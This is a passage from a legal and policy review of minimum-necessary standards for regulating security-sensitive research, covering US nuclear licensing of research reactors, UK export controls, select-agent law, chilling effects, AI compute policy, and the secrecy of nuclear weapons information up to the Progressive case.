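# Minimum-necessary regulation of security-sensitive research: nuclear, biological and frontier AI

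## What a minimum-necessary standard is and what it protects

A minimum-necessary standard is a legal rule that a restriction may go no further than its stated security purpose requires. Several laws that control dangerous research contain one. Work on reactors or pathogens produces electricity and medicines but can also help someone build a weapon, so a government can do harm by controlling it too loosely or too tightly. The standard guards against overly tight control by placing limits on the regulator rather than on researchers.

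Two statutes, one American and one British, show how legislators have worded a minimum-necessary standard. The American one is section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in the U.S. Code under *Medical, Industrial, and Commercial Licenses*. For research reactors, it requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as the agency finds will let it protect national security and public health. The agency's rules must also permit "widespread and diverse research and development".

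Section 8 of the UK's *Export Control Act 2002* limits the use of export controls, which are rules requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A minister may not use them to prohibit or regulate the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, the release of information to the public, or the passing on of information that is already public. The only exception is interference that is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)".

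Congress assumed that the Commission would regulate research reactors and told it to do so lightly, while Parliament assumed that ministers would leave scientific communication alone and let them interfere only where necessary. Both laws, though, let those they restrain judge whether they have kept within the limit. The American limit is whatever minimum "the Commission finds" sufficient, and under the British Act the Secretary of State decides what is necessary.

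### Where a law can act on research

Security-sensitive research is research whose materials, methods or results could help someone cause serious harm. A government can regulate it at six points: the people who do the work, the materials they handle, the facilities they work in, the experiments they run, private communication between researchers, and publication.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list of severe threats, and the US law on them covers people, materials and facilities. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a laboratory must register to possess, use or transfer a listed agent. The Attorney General checks people with access against criminal, immigration and security databases, and the Health Secretary may inspect the laboratory. A rule about the experiment would go further, for example by requiring a review before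 anyone makes a virus spread more easily. A rule about communication would cover an email to a colleague abroad, and a rule about publication would cover the finished paper.

Life-science policy long focused on physical controls. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Western proposals before September 2001 centred on the transfer of pathogens and on who had access to them. The American laws of 2001 and 2002 followed the same pattern, and the idea that research results might also need control gained support only later. The choice of what to control matters because locking up pathogens can prevent theft but does nothing to stop someone from misusing a published method. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, has separate questions for laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of laboratory agents, and harmful use of shared results.

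An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them as it works through data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in operations (FLOP). Some laws set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which duties begin, to pick out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Compute needs chips and data centres, so a government can monitor it roughly as it monitors a laboratory. Algorithms are ideas, which people can share in a paper or a conversation. Weights fall between compute and algorithms in how easily they can be controlled. A developer can lock them away like a pathogen sample, but if it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, copies cost almost nothing to make.

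### Six wordings of the limit

Lawmakers and judges have worded the limit on regulators in at least six ways, and cases can turn on the difference.

Under the American nuclear wording, "minimum amount", the Commission should compare all the sets of rules that would let it do its duty and pick the lightest. The British export wording, necessity, applies to a single interference. The first question is whether the government could achieve its purpose without that interference. If it could not, the interference is then cut back to what the purpose requires.

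The least-restrictive-means requirement is that no milder measure would achieve the same purpose. American courts apply it as part of strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the government must prove its law is the least speech-restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Under the weaker intermediate scrutiny, it must prove only that the law is not substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. In 2004 the Supreme Court found a federal law on sexual material online probably unconstitutional, in part because filtering software offered a less burdensome and possibly more effective way to protect children. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a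 Texas age-verification law and upheld it despite the availability of filtering software. It also called strict scrutiny "the most demanding test known to constitutional law". Lawyers are likely to cite that passage against other speech restrictions, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The difference between the two tests suggests that a ban on publishing particular research findings would be much harder to justify than a laboratory rule that happens to slow publication.

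British courts use proportionality when a public body interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, and freedom of expression is one of those rights. The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about a businessman whose assets ministers had frozen over Russia's war in Ukraine, restated its four steps:

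1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

The question about less intrusive measures is close to the American test. The fair-balance question adds a limit that a minimum-amount clause lacks. A measure with no milder alternative can still fail if it burdens the people it affects too heavily.

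How strict the test is depends on how far judges trust the government's account. The majority in *Shvidler* held that a court must assess proportionality for itself, but gave ministers a wide margin of judgement at every step because the case concerned national security and foreign policy. The dissenting judge, quoted in Mondaq's *supreme court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, objected that judges "are abdicating their responsibility" if they defer to the executive's own view of fair balance. The margin has limits. In 2013 the same court ruled against a sanctions order on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, even though ministers had tied the order to Iran's nuclear weapons programme, because they could not explain why ordinary sanctions and risk warnings were enough for other Iranian banks but not for this one.

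In the select agent statute, Congress told the Health Secretary to set security requirements "commensurate with the risk" that each agent poses. This is a loose limit, because it supports stricter rules for dangerous agents as much as lighter rules for mild ones, and it does not require the Secretary to prefer the less burdensome of two equally good precautions. Congress dealt with openness separately, by telling the Secretary to provide for "appropriate availability" of the agents for research and education.

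The phrase "minimally burdensome" comes from AI policy. It appears twice in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025. The order makes it US policy to sustain American AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and it directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The phrase resembles the nuclear clause, but its purpose is different. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission asks how little regulation will still protect security and health. The order sets a policy of light regulation, which is weaker than a minimum-necessary standard. It ties the light burden to winning a technological race, names no level of protection that the framework has to reach, and creates no right that anyone could enforce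 in court.

Except where the constitutional tests weigh aims and costs, these standards limit only the means of regulation. Someone else has to decide how much safety to require. Congress did this for nuclear energy in very general terms when, elsewhere in the U.S. Code, it made the maximum contribution to "the common defense and security" the "paramount objective" of atomic policy. Suppose that three sets of laboratory rules, each more expensive than the last, would cut the yearly chance of a theft to 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the law requires 1 in 1,000, the middle set is the minimum and the strictest set is excessive, but if the law requires 1 in 10,000, the strictest set is the minimum. A regulator can therefore fully comply with a minimum-amount clause and still impose very heavy rules if the safety target is high, or vague enough for the regulator to read it as high.

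The calculation also assumes that someone knows how much each rule improves safety. Nobody seems to know this for select agents. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025) point out in *Trimming tiers* that the US government has no mechanism for evaluating whether its policies reduce the risk.

### Five questions to put to any such standard

The table compares the clauses by whom they bind, what finding triggers a control, who carries the burden of proof, who reviews the decision, and when the control expires. The answers come from the texts themselves, and other law may fill some of the gaps they leave.

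| Standard | Whom it binds | What triggers a control | Burden of proof | Who reviews | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount, US nuclear law | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission's own finding | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Necessity, UK export law | Secretary of State | The minister's decision that interference is necessary | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Least restrictive means, US speech cases | Governments that restrict speech by content | A compelling interest and no milder measure | Government | Courts | None |
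| Proportionality, UK rights cases | Public authorities | A measure that passes all four steps | The side defending the measure | Courts, with a wide margin on security | None, but courts look at present facts |
| Commensurate with risk, US select agent law | Health Secretary | The agent's place on the list | Not stated | The Secretary, then courts, when someone loses access or registration | None, but the Secretary reviews the list every two years |
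| Minimally burdensome, US AI order | Federal officials, with no enforceable right | None; the order targets state laws | Not stated | Not stated | None |

A limit on a rule means little to people the rule doesn't reach, so it also matters whom the rule covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal laboratory policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research.

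The burden of proof probably matters most when there is little evidence, because the side that bears it loses if nobody can show whether a milder rule would work. Neither statute quoted at the start specifies which side that is.

The result also depends on when an order is judged. Under section 8, the British minister judges necessity by the circumstances when making the order, while a court judges proportionality by the circumstances when it decides the case. An export order could therefore be necessary when made and disproportionate ten years later, and section 8 alone would give nobody a ground to challenge it. A duty to review orders can fill this gap if the duty stays in force. The British sanctions law of 2018 required ministers to review every asset freeze every three years, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

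### The chilling effect and how to measure it

Regulation beyond the minimum can have a chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful research or publication because they fear the rules or find them too burdensome. This can happen even if the regulator never refuses a licence, since researchers may look at the rules and choose another topic. They have reason to fear the select agent statute, under which a violation can cost an individual up to $250,000 and an institution up to $500,000. Wells and colleagues argue that laboratories may also avoid select agents because they cannot justify the extra burden when they could study another organism. They add that the country may then be short of expertise in an outbreak. If so, a chilling effect can damage security as well as science, and even a regulator whose only goal is security would have reason to take it into account.

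Abandoned research is hard to count because it leaves no record, so researchers have to look for indirect signs, such as fewer papers, more money spent per paper, or people leaving a field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for several of these signs in the research literature on anthrax and Ebola. They found no chilling effect in the number of papers, the number of authors or the rate at which new authors entered the field, all of which rose after 2002.

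The money gives another picture. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, reports the figures from Dias and colleagues for papers per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated comparison) | 26 | 17 |

Papers about the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that factor leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only about 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures are an upper guess at what the rules cost. Funding for the regulated agents grew after the attacks of 2001, and a sudden rise in funding can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, for example if much of it goes into new buildings. The review similarly objects that the study did not consider what kind of research the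 money paid for. The two measures are still compatible, because generous funding can draw people into a field while the rules make each result more expensive. The burden would then not show up in a count of papers alone.

Totals also don't show who left, since a field can lose experienced people and gain newcomers in the same year. It therefore helps to follow the researchers most exposed to a rule and ask them why they changed course. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* does both for investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Scientists who had earlier collaborated with China published less in the life sciences after the investigations began. In interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had past, current or planned projects with Chinese colleagues, the great majority felt affected and were reluctant to start or continue such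 work. Only two had lost their funding as a direct result. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how common this reluctance is, but they give scientists' reasons for changing course, which publication counts don't record.

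## The US nuclear statute's rule for research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act has required minimum necessary regulation of research reactors since 1954, long enough to see whether such a rule changes what a regulator does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates these reactors lightly, but this seems to be more because they pose little danger than because of the statute's wording. Where the agency required more than it needed, it took decades to stop.

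A research reactor is designed to produce radiation, mainly neutrons, which scientists use to study the structure of metals and proteins, detect traces of pollutants and make medical isotopes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*, the agency regulates 31 operating research reactors, most of them at universities. The largest produces 20 megawatts of heat, while a typical commercial power reactor produces 3,000.

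### What each clause requires

Section 104 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* provides for three kinds of licence, and the limit on the regulator differs slightly between them. Section 104(a) covers reactors used to treat patients. It requires the Commission to allow "the widest amount of effective medical therapy possible" with the nuclear material available, and to impose the minimum regulation consistent with its duties. Section 104(b) covers an older group of commercial plants and includes only the minimum-regulation requirement.

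Under section 104(c), which covers research and development, the minimum regulation must satisfy the Commission's duties on security and health and also leave room for "widespread and diverse" research. The research condition matters because the lightest rule that keeps the public safe could still cost so much that only a few rich universities could run a reactor. Read literally, section 104(c) counts that against the rule. It doesn't cover cases where no rule meets both conditions. For any single reactor, though, section 104(d) gives security and safety priority by forbidding a licence that in the Commission's opinion would be "inimical" to security or to health and safety.

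The words "the Commission finds" appear in the minimum rule of section 104(c) but not in those of 104(a) and 104(b). They probably make regulations harder to challenge. A university would have to show that the Commission had no reasonable basis for finding a regulation necessary, and evidence that a lighter one would also have worked might not be enough. The 104(c) rule also limits only regulation "of the licensee", so it does not loosen the Act's separate secrecy rules for nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data.

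### Commercial licences and the 75 per cent limit

Section 103, which covers commercial licences, has no minimum rule. The Commission may set whatever conditions it needs to carry out the purposes of the Act, and a licence lasts at most 40 years before renewal. Section 103 also bars any foreign citizen from holding a licence, whereas section 104 bars only organisations under foreign control. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards must review each commercial application, and the agency must hold a hearing even if nobody objects. These requirements do not apply to most research reactors, as the NRC explained in *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026).

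The owner of a reactor that does research and also sells services therefore has good reason to keep it licensed as a research reactor. For years only an NRC regulation set the limit on sales, requiring a commercial licence if more than 50 per cent of the annual cost of owning and running the facility went on commercial activity. Congress put a more generous limit into the statute in 2019 and reworded it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The owner may now devote up to 75 per cent of a research reactor's annual costs to sales, but no more than 50 per cent of those costs to sales of energy. Sales of research and education don't count towards either limit.

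The 2019 version of the rule in the U.S. Code let an owner recover no more than 75 per cent of its annual costs through sales, whereas the 2024 version limits the share of those costs spent on the work it sells. A reactor that costs $2 million a year to run and earns $1.6 million by irradiating materials for companies recovers 80 per cent of its costs, which would have broken the 2019 limit. If that work takes up only 40 per cent of the running costs, the reactor is well within the 2024 limit. A university can now profit from such work without losing its research licence.

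Congress said in 2019 that its purpose was to encourage private investment in research and test reactors. The NRC updated its regulations to match the statute in April 2026. It estimated that the new rule would save the agency and the reactors' owners only about $44,000 in total, and it did not expect the rule to prompt anyone to apply for a research licence.

The minimum rule's coverage depends on commercial purpose, so a facility can lose its protection without being any more dangerous. SHINE Medical Technologies, for example, plans to produce molybdenum-99, a medical isotope, in a facility that isn't a power reactor, but it needs a commercial licence because it will sell what it makes.

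### Why Congress limited the regulator

Section 104 does not state a reason for the minimum rule, but its original structure suggests that Congress wanted to encourage experimentation while the technology was young, and accepted fuller control once reactors became an ordinary business. The 1954 Act let private companies own reactors before anyone had shown that nuclear power could be profitable. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, section 104(b) originally covered research and development "leading to the demonstration of the practical value" of reactors for industry. Congress thus applied the lightest regulation to medical treatment, research and experimental power plants, and gave the regulator more discretion over commercial plants under section 103.

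In 1970 Congress moved new commercial plants to section 103, which has no minimum rule, while plants already licensed under section 104(b), which has one, kept their licences. This allows a useful comparison between similar power plants operating under different statutory wording. According to a footnote in the NRC's *Commercial Non-Power Production or Utilization Facilities* (2026), more than half of the currently licensed commercial nuclear plants hold section 104(b) licences, and the Commission has always applied the same safety and security requirements to both groups.

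The Commission may have believed that its requirements were already the minimum for any power plant, or it may have paid little attention to the difference. In either case, its requirements were no lighter under the minimum rule than without it. It is therefore hard to attribute the light treatment of research reactors to the wording of section 104(c), unless some practice can be traced to that clause.

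### How the Commission regulates research reactors

Most of the differences between research reactors and power plants follow from physics. *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (NRC, 2024) describes the 30 operating facilities that qualify for the NRC's lightest licence. In 26 of them, the core sits in a tank or pool of water that carries away the heat left after shutdown. Of those 26, 24 need no emergency cooling system because they do not produce enough heat to damage the fuel, even after running for a long time at full power. The emergency planning zone, the area in which an operator must prepare to protect the public, often ends at the walls of the reactor room.

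The NRC also adjusts its inspections to risk, completing a round every year at reactors of 2 megawatts or more and every two years at smaller ones. It is stricter about operators, who must pass a written examination and a hands-on test. Each licence covers only one reactor and lasts six years, during which the operator takes a written test every two years and an operating test every year.

Very small teams have to meet these demands. Some low-power reactors have one part-time employee, and even the higher-power ones may have only four or five full-time staff, who handle licensing on top of their other work. A requirement that a power company would easily meet could occupy much of a university team's time.

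Security rules depend on how attractive the nuclear material would be to a thief and how much radioactive material is on site. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC advised reactor owners to consider further precautions and later required some, including personnel screening, access controls, alarms, and searches of vehicles and packages. The agency keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the lightest measures that would work. Congress itself ordered the fingerprinting and criminal record checks for people with unescorted access, which the minimum rule could not prevent because it binds only the NRC.

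The change of fuel was more far-reaching. Many research reactors used highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), which a thief could use in a bomb if the enrichment were high enough. In 1986 the Commission adopted a rule limiting its use, and reactors have since converted to low-enriched fuel. Conversion makes the fuel less useful to a thief rather than adding guards around it. The minimum rule did not stop the Commission from requiring conversion.

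When the NRC adopted the uranium rule, it declined to apply its Backfit Rule, which protects existing power plants from new requirements. The Backfit Rule generally requires the NRC to show that a change would make a plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost, and the owner can appeal. The NRC excludes research reactors from the Backfit Rule, citing the minimum clause as the underlying reason. A university therefore lacks the established procedure that a power company can use to demand a justification, and has to rely on the clause's general instruction to the NRC.

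When Kristine Svinicki, then the NRC's chairman, voted on the renewal rule in 2020, she noted in *Comments of Chairman Kristine L. Svinicki on SECY-19-0062* that neither the Backfit Rule nor the minimum clause would cover a commercial facility such as SHINE's. She also called the Commission's earlier thinking on whether the Backfit Rule covered non-power facilities "superficial, at best". In January 2026 the NRC extended the Backfit Rule to such commercial facilities but not to research reactors.

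The NRC says that since 1990 it has imposed requirements on non-power facilities through only four rulemakings and six orders of its own, and it offers this as evidence that it respects the clause. This low count doesn't show that each requirement was the lightest available, and it leaves out burdens imposed in other ways, such as through guidance and requests for information. For research reactors, the heaviest of these other burdens came with licence renewal.

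It is also unclear whether research with reactors has become more "widespread". Since 1958 the NRC and its predecessor have overseen the decommissioning of some 80 research and test reactors, far more than the 31 that still operate. Owners close reactors for many reasons, including age and falling demand, so the closures don't prove that regulation was the cause, though they do mean that minimum regulation was not enough to keep those reactors open.

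### The Columbia reactor and the missing standards

Around 1970, Columbia University sought a licence to operate a small research reactor on its Manhattan campus, and local groups opposed it. A licensing board of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused the licence. Judge Oakes of the federal appeals court later recounted that the board would not say whether the reactor was safe because the Commission had no objective standards for judging possible accidents at such a reactor.

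An appeal board inside the Commission held more hearings, with twelve technical experts, and overturned the refusal in May 1972. *United States v. City of New York*, a later case about the reactor, quotes the board's conclusion that the licence would "not be inimical to the health and safety of the public". Section 104(d) requires any licence to pass this test, which does not depend on the minimum rule. The appeals court upheld the decision in *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge Oakes dissented because the Commission still had no safety standards for teaching and research reactors and had prepared no environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 1974, over a dissent by Justice Douglas.

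Light regulation had left Columbia worse off in one respect. Because there was no written standard, Columbia could not show the licensing board that it had met one, and it had to go through a second round of hearings. A regulator that takes a minimum rule to mean writing fewer standards may make its decisions less predictable for the researchers the rule is meant to help.

The appeal board also found the NRC's ordinary radiation limits unduly restrictive as a test for rare accidents. Those limits cap the dose that a member of the public may receive in a year from a reactor's normal operation, and the cap was then 0.5 rem (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). The board's finding is close to the spirit of the minimum rule, although the NRC's later account of it doesn't mention the clause.

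The agency went on using the ordinary limits anyway, and in 1994 the test became five times stricter. The NRC's history of the standard for research reactors, excluding the higher-risk ones that it calls testing facilities, runs as follows:

| Period | Accident dose to a member of the public that the agency would generally accept |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | Under 0.5 rem |
| 1994 to January 2025 | 0.1 rem |
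| Since January 2025 | 1 rem |

In 1994 the NRC lowered its general dose limit for the public. This made the accident test for research reactors stricter, apparently without anyone deciding that they needed a stricter test. When the NRC later set a separate limit for research reactors, it chose 1 rem because the Environmental Protection Agency recommends no sheltering or evacuation below that dose. It also cited the 1972 decision as its basis for calling the old test too strict. Despite the minimum clause, the agency had for three decades measured research reactors against a limit far below one that its own appeal board had already rejected as too strict.

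### Sixteen years to simplify licence renewal

The Atomic Energy Act sets no time limit on research licences. The Commission added a 40-year maximum by regulation and usually renewed licences for 20 years. Renewal was mostly paperwork until 1976, when the NRC began repeating the full technical review that a new reactor would receive.

A backlog of renewal applications then built up. The agency suspended renewals for several years after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, and it deferred many more after the attacks of September 2001. Applicants added to the delays by submitting incomplete safety reports, partly because staff who knew the reactor had left. The delays took up staff time and created uncertainty, but no reactor had to close while it waited, because an owner who applied on time could keep operating under the old licence.

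In April 2008 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to make licence renewal more efficient. That October the staff listed indefinite licences as an option and noted that, with maintenance and repair, research reactors "can have indefinite lives". A 2009 interim policy gave reactors below 2 megawatts a shorter review and kept the full review for the rest. The NRC did not publish the final rule until December 30, 2024, more than 16 years after the commissioners' instruction.

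Under the NRC's new rule, most research reactors can hold licences that never expire. Their owners must instead send the agency an updated safety report at least every five years. The agency said it made the change because the reactors pose little radiological risk, have few problems with ageing parts, and change little in design over time. It described the change as consistent with the minimum rule in the Act. All three reasons rest on decades of operating experience, so the agency could probably have reached the same conclusion much earlier.

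The expected savings are modest. The NRC expects reactor owners to save a total of $5.5 million over 20 years, before discounting, and expects to save $12 million itself. An average facility would save between $78,000 and $166,000 over that period, or roughly $4,000 to $8,000 a year. These figures suggest that renewal was more an irritation than a threat to research, but they count only direct costs and would not include the loss if a university gave up its reactor to avoid renewal.

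The rule also changed the definition of a testing facility, a category of reactor with stricter requirements. The NRC had put reactors above 10 megawatts in this category, along with reactors above 1 megawatt that had certain design features. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that runs a 20-megawatt reactor in Maryland, objected that the 10-megawatt threshold was arbitrary. The NRC conceded that the technical basis for both thresholds was "not explicitly documented" and that power alone does not show how risky a reactor is. A reactor now counts as a testing facility if an accident could expose someone outside to more than 1 rem of radiation.

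### The fuel failure at NIST

NIST's reactor had a serious failure on February 3, 2021, while operators were restarting it after a January refuelling. Staff had failed to latch one fuel element properly during the refuelling. The element moved out of position, blocked the flow of cooling water, and overheated as the power rose. NucNet's *Unplanned Events* reports that the metal cladding around the fuel failed within minutes. Detectors picked up radiation in the air leaving the building, and the reactor shut down automatically.

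The failure contaminated several workers, but their doses stayed well below the limits for radiation workers. In *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Center*, the NRC put the possible dose beyond NIST's property at less than 1 millirem, against an annual public limit of 100. This supports the argument that research reactors pose little danger to their neighbours, since the safety systems kept the release small even when fuel failed in a reactor at the top of the size range.

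NRC inspectors found seven apparent violations in how NIST ran the reactor. The licence already required staff to check that every fuel element they had handled was locked in place before operating the reactor, so a missing rule did not cause the failure. The inspectors also judged the written procedures for refuelling, startup and emergencies inadequate. NRC inspections cover fuel handling and procedures and are due every year for a reactor of this size, yet the inadequate procedures were still in use. The NRC's inspector general later examined the agency's oversight of research reactors, as Nuclear News' *Research and test reactor oversight probed by NRC IG* (2023) reported.

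The NRC and NIST settled the case through mediation-style talks, and in August 2022 the NRC issued an order that made NIST's promised improvements binding. According to NIST, the NRC imposed no fine and issued no formal notice of violation. NIST still needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactor because the fuel had exceeded its temperature limit. The NRC gave permission on March 9, 2023, after approving a stronger licence requirement for checking the latches, and kept the reactor under closer inspection.

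The new latch requirement means that the old one was too weak, at least for this reactor. A regulator can only set the minimum using what it knows, and an accident may show that the minimum should have been higher. The reactor was out of use for more than two years, and NucNet reports that nearly half of US neutron work is done at the NIST centre. For the scientists who depended on it, a more thorough inspection of the refuelling would almost certainly have been less disruptive than the shutdown. The lost research time has to be weighed in any argument that "widespread and diverse" research calls for fewer checks.

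### The reform of the Commission since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which calls for changes across the agency's rules. In February 2026 the NRC (2026) called this work a "wholesale review" of its regulations and said a set of proposed rules would follow. The change to the 75 per cent limit was not part of that review, because the agency had already started on that change to comply with Congress.

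One part of the order tells the NRC to streamline public hearings. The NRC explains in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) that the Act requires a hearing before anyone may build a commercial plant or a testing facility, even if nobody objects. Ordinary research reactors are already exempt, because Congress left them out of the requirement. A specific exemption like this gives an applicant more certainty than the minimum rule does, because it leaves the NRC nothing to decide.

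A separate order from 2025 requires the NRC to set dates on which some of its regulations will expire unless it extends them. The agency did so in *The Sunset Rule* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The first provisions it chose were easy to give up. According to *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, they include two hearing procedures from 2004 that nobody has ever used and rules for drug-testing laboratories that plant owners no longer run.

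The expiry requirement also has large exceptions for regulations that a statute requires and for those that belong to the agency's permit system. The NRC relied on both exceptions when it left an expiry date out of its April 2026 rule on research licences. The regulations on getting and keeping a licence, which matter most to a university reactor, will therefore probably stay in force until the Commission changes them.

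## Secrecy of nuclear weapons information and the limits on banning publication

Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate research reactors as lightly as it could, but in the same Act it didn't tell officials to keep secrecy about nuclear weapons to a minimum. Information about these weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it until officials release it. The firmest limit on the officials' power is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press and makes it very hard for the government to ban a publication in advance.

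### What counts as Restricted Data

From 1940, before any government required it, several physicists withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote an account of probably the most important withheld result, a measurement indicating that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The episode is good evidence that publishing a single result can matter, even when a weapon also needs rare materials and huge factories.

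The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, treated all atomic-energy information as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it was created. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some of this information around the end of the war. Congress kept the controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected information Restricted Data.

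Under the current definition in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Restricted Data means "all data" concerning any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Because of the third subject, much of the reactor physics that universities teach would be secret if officials had not released it.

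The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who produced the data or how. A private laboratory can create Restricted Data without ever seeing a government document, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

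The Act makes it a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Producing the data is not in itself a crime. The original 1946 text, reprinted in Udell's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), set a maximum of ten years in prison for the "reason to believe" offence and allowed the death penalty where the offender meant to injure the country. It required no licence for research on devices that use atomic energy, and its ban on making atomic weapons did not cover weapons research, so a physicist could lawfully work out on paper how a bomb functions.

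### The duty to declassify

Congress rewrote the secrecy rules in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private companies.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons data covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| When officials may release data | Publication would not adversely affect defence and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to defence and security |
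| Review | From time to time | From time to time, with continuous review as well |
| Stated purpose of free exchange | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, and public understanding |

The change to "undue risk" lets officials release data that carries some risk. Read literally, the 1946 wording ruled out publication that would do any harm at all. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* also requires officials to declassify data they find poses no undue risk. This is the closest the secrecy rules come to a minimum-necessary standard.

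This limit on secrecy is weak because officials themselves make the finding needed to release data, and they have no deadline. If they do nothing, the data stays secret. Reactor owners are better protected, since the regulator has to act before it can impose a new burden. The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, also needs the Defense Department's agreement to release data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the President decides if they disagree. Some data removed from the Restricted Data category remains secret as ordinary defence information, and officials can later return weapons design data to the category.

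Congress also directed officials to be guided by the principle that the spread of scientific and technical information should be "permitted and encouraged", to allow a "free interchange of ideas and criticism". But the principle applies only as far as security allows, and it gives scientists no right to publish.

### When a court may ban publication

A prior restraint is a government ban on material that has not yet been published. American courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for national security. It suggested that in wartime the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of troops.

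The Court returned to the subject in 1971, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. According to the New York Law Journal, the government had by then largely stopped relying on a statute and claimed an inherent power to block publications that posed a grave and immediate danger. The *Times* answered that without a statute a court could impose a ban only if publication would lead "directly and almost unavoidably" to disaster. The newspapers won six to three.

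Lawyers usually read the 1971 case as allowing a court to ban publication only if it threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That test comes from an opinion that only two justices supported, so its authority is less certain than its frequent use suggests. The decision also left open how much difference a statute would make, and the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the government to ask a court for an order against someone about to break its secrecy rules.

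### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government asked a court to block publication of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and he maintained that everything in the article was already public. The magazine's editor wanted to show that official secrecy hindered public debate without protecting the country.

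On February 27 the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details, as Judge Robert Warren recounted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. Warren temporarily banned publication the next day and held a full hearing on March 26.

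Both sides submitted statements from distinguished scientists. The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the hydrogen bomb, stated that the design in the article did not appear in the public literature. Warren agreed after reading the documents. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and guess correctly. He compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

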